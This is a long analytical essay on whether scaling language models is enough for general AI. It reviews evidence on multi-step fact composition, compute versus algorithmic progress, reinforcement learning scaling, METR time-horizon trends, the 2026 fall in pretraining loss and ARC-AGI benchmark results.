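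Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers, friends and enemies, but included only some of them in pretraining statements that combined facts. The best of nine data formats gave 76% accuracy on new two-step questions about those people, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2% in every format. Without the combined statements, increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about scale, but it suggests that the networks learned links between particular people rather than a method they could apply to anyone.

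Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes failures on two-step questions to how later training stores facts. A model taught that a woman is now a citizen of Japan learns to output the word "Japan". But it can name her country's head of state only if its middle layers represent her country as they normally represent Japan. Shi added a term to the training loss that rewards this match. The training included no two-step questions, yet accuracy on them rose from 30% to 71% in one model with 7 billion parameters, above the 54% it scored with facts from its original training. Shi's model had already learned a lot about Japan, so Karmim's team could still be right about facts that are new at both steps.

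Both fixes fall outside the strict reading but are small enough to fit the broad one.

### Does scale close the gap?

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often models fail a two-step question when they can answer each step separately. Their tasks included naming the capital of the country where a park is located and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

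| Comparison | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to its reasoning model, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models do better, but the gains shrink as models grow, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Larger models may also have memorised more of the combined answers, so these gains could overstate how much better they compose. Reasoning helped OpenAI's models more than DeepSeek's, though o4-mini may have differed from GPT-4o in ways other than reasoning.

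Writing out the steps largely avoids the problem, because the model can read its first answer back before it looks up the second. Reinforcement learning can extend this ability to longer chains of facts. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) trained a model on chains of one to three facts, rewarding it for following the correct path. On chains longer than any in that training, the model scored higher than with training on worked examples alone, by 7.5% for four facts and 11.1% for five.

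On the broad reading, then, the failure to join facts without writing out the steps isn't a serious obstacle for most office work. It may matter more in research. A model can tell from a question about Russ's spouse which facts to look up, but a scientist often doesn't know that two facts belong together. A model can't write out the steps between two ideas until something has prompted it to recall both.

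### Outperforming every source

A model that imitates people might seem unable to surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed otherwise with a chess model that learned only from records of games and could sometimes outplay everyone in them. The model transcends its sources if its average score on a test is higher than the best individual source's:

R(model) > max R(sourceᵢ)

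In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways this can happen and what data each requires. They tested all three using text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world.

In skill denoising, the experts' mistakes cancel out. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the wrong answers were scattered, so the most common answer was usually right. The model has to choose its most probable answer, because sampling answers at random would lower its accuracy to about 20%. The method also fails if the experts share a misconception.

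Skill selection works even with shared misconceptions, as long as people write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if this average over the test questions is positive:

average of (score of a − score of b) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text) > 0

A lawyer might be right about law 90% of the time and about cooking 30% of the time, and a cook might have the opposite record. Each averages 60% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates their combined text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time on both subjects. If each writes half the text on both subjects, the model is right 60% of the time, which is no better than either person's average.

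Skill generalisation requires composition, or combining facts from different experts, because no single expert knows the whole answer. For this to work, the model must represent different experts' knowledge in a common form, and the training data must contain many examples of combining facts. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew, correctly answered 34% of questions that needed facts from two different experts. Simple shortcuts would have scored 20%. Varied phrasing raised the model's score to 37%, and writing out the steps raised it to over 60%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples, which matches what Karmim's team found about exposure. Here, though, some of the ability carried over to combinations that no expert knew.

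The first two kinds of transcendence can make a model extremely well informed and more accurate than any one person, so they are strong reasons to expect broad competence from pooled data. But they can't produce an answer that none of the sources contains, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Linking separate literatures

Scientific research would gain a lot from models that can combine knowledge from different fields. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave Patel an example from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found a formula for how pairs of zeros of the Riemann zeta function are spaced. He happened to talk to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model that knows both fields shouldn't need such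 a conversation to make the connection. Sanderson found it bizarre that models with such broad knowledge weren't finding many links of this kind, though he saw the first signs of them doing so.

He contrasted this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof connects elliptic curves with modular forms, and mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask whether they were connected. A model might be very good at connecting existing theories and still be poor at building new ones.

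There is some evidence that the ability to see such parallels doesn't simply grow with model size. In the small networks studied in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), compositional reasoning improved steadily as the networks got larger, but analogical reasoning was best at medium widths and harder to learn in the widest network. The training settings were the same at every size, so better settings might remove the effect.

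Possible links also have to be checked once they are found. In *Terence Tao*, Patel compared the astronomer Johannes Kepler to a language model that tries random relationships until one fits. Tao, a mathematician, agreed that Kepler went through many bad ideas, including a theory that the planets' orbits fit around the five regular solids. That theory was off by about 10%, and Kepler could tell only because Tycho Brahe had spent decades making observations ten times more precise than earlier ones. Tao thinks verification deserves as much credit as ideas, and doubts that coming up with hypotheses is still the bottleneck in science.

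Nobody knows how much science could gain from linking what is already known, but the gain would depend on checking the links that models propose. As a hypothetical example, a thousand research fields make about 500,000 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 hides an important link, there are 50 to find. A model that recognises all 50 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs would produce about 5,000 false leads, so only about one lead in a hundred would be real. A computer can sort through leads quickly in mathematics, but in medicine each one might take years of trials.

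### Skills that nobody has recorded

Combining datasets can't help if the data doesn't exist. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy, because of privacy, and few of high-stakes business or government negotiations. Some factory tools appear in hardly any videos. The post argues that AI could not learn such skills from the little data available, because it needs far more data than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to master the game StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less.

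Factory tools matter less here because the definition of general AI excludes manual work. Therapy and negotiation count, but much of what they require appears in textbooks, case studies, novels and ordinary conversations. A model that is good at combining what it learns from different datasets might need only a little data on therapy itself. Developers can also pay therapists to role-play sessions. AlphaStar is a poor guide to how much data this would take because it was trained only on StarCraft. The robot experiments show how much a model can gain from earlier training on other things.

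The objection is strongest for knowledge that people pick up on the job and never write down. A trainee therapist also sees few recordings, but learns from supervised practice with real clients. A model with frozen parameters can't learn from practice in the same way, so the missing data is partly a continual learning problem. Training a model through role-play also requires a way to grade it, and the benefits of therapy may take months to appear.

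A model can do at most 1 − m(1 − c) of all cognitive tasks, where m is the share of tasks with no useful dataset and c is the share of those that the model can do by composition. Nobody has measured m or c, but the amount of composition needed to reach the model question's 95% pass mark depends on m. If a fifth of tasks have no dataset, a model that does all the other tasks perfectly must still do at least three-quarters of that fifth by composition. If only one task in twenty lacks a dataset, the same model can pass without any composition.

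### What this does to the probability

The evidence affects the strict and broad readings differently, mainly because written reasoning makes up for much of what larger networks fail to do without writing out their reasoning. The directions of these effects, given below, are judgements.

| Result | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large models gain from pooled robot data | Slightly up | Slightly up |
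| GPT-4 combines five skills in new ways | Up | Up |
| Models infer hidden facts from scattered clues | Slightly up | Slightly up |
| Llama 3's two-step gap stops shrinking at 70 billion parameters | Down | Little change, since models can write out the steps |
| Small models can't combine facts about people they have seen only separately | Down | Slightly down, since developers can add combined examples |
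| Small changes to training or architecture largely fix this | Little change, since they aren't scaling | Up |
| Practice on short chains of facts helps with longer ones | No change | Up |
| Some skills have no dataset | Down | Slightly down, since developers can create some of the data |

The forecaster described earlier gave 10% to the strict reading and 35% to the broad one. If this evidence as a whole is twice as likely when scaling in the strict sense isn't enough as when it is, the 10% should fall to about 5%. If it is 1.25 times as likely when scaling in the broad sense is enough as when it isn't, the 35% should rise to about 40%. Larger changes would be hard to justify, because most of the experiments used small models or questions that specified what to combine.

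A better test would be to train models of several sizes on research published before a certain date, then count how many later-discovered links between fields each model finds without hints. If the count rose steadily with size, even the strict reading would deserve a higher probability. If it stayed flat until someone changed how the models learn, that would support Sutskever's view that scale can't supply what is missing.

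## How much of past progress came from scale

Small experiments on combining skills can only suggest what the largest models will do. The history of language models since 2012 also provides evidence. We have good reason to extrapolate from past gains if most of them came from larger training runs, but if most came from new ideas, extrapolating means assuming that such ideas will keep arriving.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

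Researchers measure better methods in the same unit as compute. A method that reaches a given loss with half the compute doubles effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

Efficiency is how many times less compute the methods need than those of some earlier reference year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly methods improved, using more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a parameter or a token contributes more to performance each year. They estimated that better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or about 2.7-fold growth a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so together the two increase effective compute roughly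 13-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms, which works out to 38% for methods and 62% for compute.

The split between gains from scale and gains from better methods is uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put the total gain that Ho's team found at about 22,000-fold. They cite Whitfill's objection that models with more compute also tend to have better measured efficiency, so some of the gains attributed to methods in a statistical fit can actually come from compute. Correcting for this might reduce the total to a tenth of that figure.

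Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

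| Estimate of progress in methods | Growth a year | Methods' share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7-fold | 38% | 62% |
| The same, slow end of the interval | 1.8-fold | 27% | 73% |
| The same, fast end of the interval | 6.3-fold | 53% | 47% |
| After Whitfill's correction | 2.0-fold | 30% | 70% |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes | 1.9-fold | 28% | 72% |

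The shares all assume fivefold growth in compute. Compute contributed more to progress than methods did on almost all of these estimates, as Ho's team also concluded.

Better data is hard to classify. The strict reading allows more data but leaves open whether cleaner data counts, whereas Amodei's list of what matters includes data quality. If better data counts as scaling, the methods' share in Patel and Han's experiment falls from 28% to about 10%. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and some methods behave very differently between the two scales.

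### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach's team tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on the main innovations of the period, removing each from a system to measure what it contributed. At small scale, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from published studies that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, the two groups accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, and combined improvements often gave less than the product of their separate effects.

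They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM kept widening. They extrapolated that difference to the largest models and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every size.

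A little algebra shows why the advantage grows. Suppose the old method's loss above the floor is a/C^α and the new method's is b/C^β, where C is compute. To match a new model trained with C, the old method needs this many times as much compute:

advantage = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the advantage grows with compute, even if nobody invents anything further.

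This means there is no single correct way to divide the credit between scale and algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a sparse network is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who moves from an ordinary network at 10²⁰ to a sparse one at 10²⁵ increases effective compute 400,000-fold. The new design appears to contribute a factor of 1.1 if the developer switches before scaling up, and a factor of 4 if the developer switches afterwards. Both calculations are correct, but in logarithms the design gets less than 1% of the credit in the first case and 11% in the second.

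Defenders of scaling can cite the results of Gundlach's team to argue that one good architecture and a lot of compute produced most of a decade's gains. But a company that had kept scaling LSTMs would have needed thousands of times more compute by 2023, more than anyone could have bought. The history is therefore good evidence for scaling the right design, but it gives little reason to think that whichever design is current will be good enough.

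An idea whose benefit grows with scale can look worthless in a small test, which complicates Sutskever's claim that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. Some of the alternatives now being tried on small models could be ideas of this kind.

Small improvements can add up without any change of scale. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train one small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 changes cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, or about 4% per change. Some of this comes from tuning to one small target, so the full gain may not carry over to large models. The broad reading still allows this sort of progress, while the strict reading excludes it.

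### Were reasoning models a new idea?

The first reasoning models, in 2024, are the most disputed case. GPT-4 could already work through a problem step by step when asked. Reinforcement learning trained o1 to reason at much greater length, check its work and abandon failing approaches. Developers could then also use compute to run reinforcement learning for longer and to generate longer answers.

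The gains from reasoning came without better pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI also tried a much larger pretraining run, which produced GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is the best argument that reasoning was a new idea, since scaling up pretraining had not produced the same abilities.

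One argument for counting reasoning models as more scaling is that little about their methods was new. The network was still a transformer, and reinforcement learning is decades old. OpenAI says that GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning motivated the later training, so larger pretraining runs had supplied the ability that reinforcement learning then developed. Scores also rose steadily with the compute used for training and for answering, much as loss had fallen with more compute in pretraining.

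Someone applying the model question's tenfold test in 2023 would probably have counted reasoning training as a new idea, at least for mathematics, because GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and was still much worse than o1 at mathematics. Reasoning training counts as scaling under the model question only because every method in use by the end of 2026 is allowed. But a larger GPT trained with reinforcement learning was already anticipated in the 2020 forum poll and in Gwern's essay of the same year, so counting it as scaling is not simply a change of definition after the fact. The success of reasoning models is therefore evidence for the broad reading and against the strict one.

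### How well reinforcement learning scales

A method can work very well at first and still be expensive to extend. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One showed scores on a mathematics contest rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other showed them rising with inference compute. On a logarithmic scale both lines were roughly straight, but the line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep. To get the same gain:

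increase in reinforcement learning compute = (increase in inference compute)²

Matching the gain from 10 times the inference compute therefore takes 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, and matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

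Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it started as a tiny part of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Ord later thought there was room for about one tenfold increase before that point and another after it. If this is right, reasoning models brought a large gain that developers can't repeat in the same way.

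The comparison may be less damaging than it looks, because a company pays for training once but for inference every time a customer asks a question. With billions of questions to answer, 100 times the reinforcement learning may be a better purchase than 10 times the inference for each one. The slope also comes from one model and one contest, so a better training method could change it.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to examine how much the training method matters. They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Some choices of method raised the ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly training approached it. They could predict the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. These results partly supply the public scaling law that Patel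 said was missing. They also suggest that adding compute to any one recipe will eventually stop helping, although a larger pretrained model had a higher ceiling. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the curves don't show whether the skill carries over to other work.

Another worry is that recent gains come from spending more and more on inference for each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this. One reader suggested checking whether inference cost is doubling faster than the length of task that models can complete. If it isn't, models are getting more done for each dollar.

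### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning models were important, progress should have accelerated when they arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
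- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. This method penalises a curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly.

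Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

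The three that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may be much smaller in other kinds of work. Faster growth in training compute probably didn't cause it, since training compute has grown close to fivefold a year throughout. This is more evidence that the change came from how developers used compute, not just how much they had.

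The dates only partly fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on Epoch's own index sped up by 90% from April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% from October. The first acceleration began before OpenAI released o1 later that year. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't reason at length, was already unusually good at software. Reinforcement learning may have started to help before models produced long chains of reasoning.

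nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so the leading edge of the field had not sped up twice. He asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was the same effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later. METR instead credits most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI doing research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, got a good fit from a jump at the large Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, which would leave room for scale, AI assistance and better training together.

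### Where the trends stand

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizons for a series of leading models.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. If we use the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the second doubling time is 4.8 months, which is still shorter than the first.

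The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks left that the newest models fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizon estimates are less reliable than the trend, since counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

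Even if the trend on these tasks is reliable, it may not predict how well AI does ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real projects are messier than tests, and the quality of their results often can't be checked automatically.

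The Epoch Capabilities Index was also still rising in November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a record 174 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. That 20-point gain in a year is nearly as large as the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Ord's argument suggests that progress should have slowed somewhat once reinforcement learning required a lot of compute. The index shows no slowdown, but pretraining had started to improve again by then, which could have hidden one.

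### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on the same sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly.

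The ratio depends a good deal on which earlier period is used for comparison. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08 in at most 15 months. This was nearly all of the decline before 2026, because the loss hardly changed again until after GPT-5.2. The recent pace is at most about two and a half times as fast as the pace of that step. The chart looks more like progress that stopped for almost three years and then resumed than like a steady trend that suddenly accelerated.

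Such a pause has ordinary explanations. OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, You told Transformer, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. He thought tying up so many for months "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also had customers to serve and experiments to run. Reinforcement learning was also a cheaper way to improve models at the time.

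gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the pause explains most of the fall. In this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in about March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power in quick succession. Greg Brockman had described that spring's model as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It gives AI assistance only a smaller part in the fall, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

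GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. In the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above the floor. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the 0.76 of the mathematical breakthroughs would therefore take about 20 times the compute if the floor on this test is 0.5, but about 300 times if it is 0.65. The floor is unknown, but extra compute alone would be enough if it is below about 0.57 and the model at 0.76 used about as much compute as Astra. The steep fall in loss therefore doesn't prove that methods improved, although it would be odd if two years of research had contributed nothing.

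Part of the fall might come from the test. OpenAI warns in footnotes that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. If recent models trained on a larger share of code, the fall in their loss on code would overstate their gain in general ability. Mowshowitz raises another possible problem, which is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some earlier progress, but it can't explain a fall that came two years later.

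Data from other companies make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, reports Anthropic's losses, which also fall over time. Their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different tests.

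| Possible cause of the fall | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Much more compute after a pause | Up | Up |
| Many improvements to known methods | Down, since the old recipe had stalled | Up |
| AI helping with the research | Little change | Up, if what it finds are improvements to known methods |
| An unpublished idea as important as the transformer | Down | Down |
| More code in training, or another artefact | No change | No change |

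The first two probably account for most of it. OpenAI has not disclosed any idea as important as the transformer, but it has not published its methods, so outsiders can't rule one out.

Loss and ability have diverged twice. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss hardly moved while abilities rose faster than before. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index both stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model with a lower loss could gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors did. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered could also fail to show a real acceleration.

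The separation weakens the claim that lower loss is the main source of new abilities but doesn't refute it, because the mathematical results came with a lower loss.

### What the record can say about sufficiency

The record is good evidence for continued progress from scaling on the broad reading, because developers found another use for compute when larger pretraining runs became impractical, then returned to pretraining when they had enough chips. It is weaker evidence on the strict reading, because progress in the years after GPT-4 depended on a change of method.

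It is harder to judge whether scaling is sufficient, because the trends on these charts already include gains from better methods. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index to 2030 assumes that developers will keep improving their methods as fast as they have since 2024. On Ho's central estimate, a further 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take about three and a half years if methods keep improving and compute keeps growing at their past rates. If methods stopped improving, as the strict reading requires, it would take nearly six years, provided there were enough data, power and money.

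The record also does not show which inventions further progress will need. Between 2017 and 2026, developers kept making progress with improvements smaller than the transformer. This gives some support to the broad reading, but it covers only nine years, and that period began with an idea whose advantage grew as developers scaled it up. Someone in 2016 could have fitted a similar trend to the progress of older networks without knowing that the transformer would be needed to continue it.

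The measures also provide little evidence about whether AI can learn a job over months or work on a goal that keeps changing, and general AI would have to do both.

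## Whether scaled models can handle new kinds of problem

Both sides of the dispute over scaling expect models to keep improving on tasks like those they were trained on, so rising scores on familiar kinds of test can't settle it. They disagree about problems unlike the training data. Gwern expects a large enough model to learn general procedures that work on these too, while Sutskever thinks models generalise far worse than people. In 2026 models went from almost zero to full marks on the best-known test of this ability, and they proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from scale.

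### Why novelty is hard to test

A question is no longer new to a model that has trained on it. Companies train models on much of the public web, so published test questions and answers often end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it in widely used tests, and say models often reach nearly full marks on a leading test within two years of its release.

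Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer who has seen a few public examples can produce many more. The developer has a model write and solve similar puzzles, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that this can yield millions of puzzles, which leaves little that is new in the secret ones. The Foundation believes this has happened to its own earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

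There is also no agreed way to measure how new a problem is. For its latest test, a collection of small games, the Foundation compares the lengths of the programs that solve them. Suppose two games each take 1,000 lines of code to solve. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This is a sensible way to compare games with each other, but judging whether they are new to a model requires comparing them with its training data, which nobody outside the AI companies can do.

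### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. He argued that general intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, so a system's existing skills are a poor measure of it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses rules with several steps.

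ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player had to learn in the earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player makes, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains:

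score for a level = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI once it had used five times as many moves as a person, so any level it finished would earn at least 4%. The scores below 1% at launch therefore meant models were failing nearly every level, not just solving them slowly.

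| Version | Typical time for a person | Early results | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a puzzle | 20% in 2020, 55.5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 5 minutes a puzzle | 24% in 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A few minutes a game | 0.37% in March 2026 | 100% |

The early results for the first two versions come from public contests that tightly limit computing power. The best results come from commercial models, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists by date. The contest entries have nearly caught up on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2026 the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI with no internet access, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

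Costs have fallen as well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the cost of a puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI at $4,500 for OpenAI's o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2, about a year later. The games are still expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At most 110 of the 135 games are not public, so the run cost at least $170 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

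Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The alternative also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and summarises it when it gets too long.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
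| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) drew attention to the difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but software built for the test is not. This distinction is reasonable, because in an earlier experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second column is the fairer comparison with them.

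### Did the models learn to learn?

In the spring, models often failed by treating a new game as an old one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this of a system that relies on its training data. By September, Astra was inventing a compact notation for each game and using it to track objects and plan moves. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, so Astra can't simply have memorised them.

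Training aimed at the test could still explain part of the gain. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a Witness game used common mechanics, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody has published a similar check on Astra, where it would matter more because Astra's score is much higher.

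The scores give some support to the idea that scaling helps models handle new kinds of problem. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 nine days apart. Sonnet scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Haiku scored 89% and 2.8%. If the models differ mainly in size, size matters much more when the task is less familiar. But Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes or training methods, so this evidence is only suggestive.

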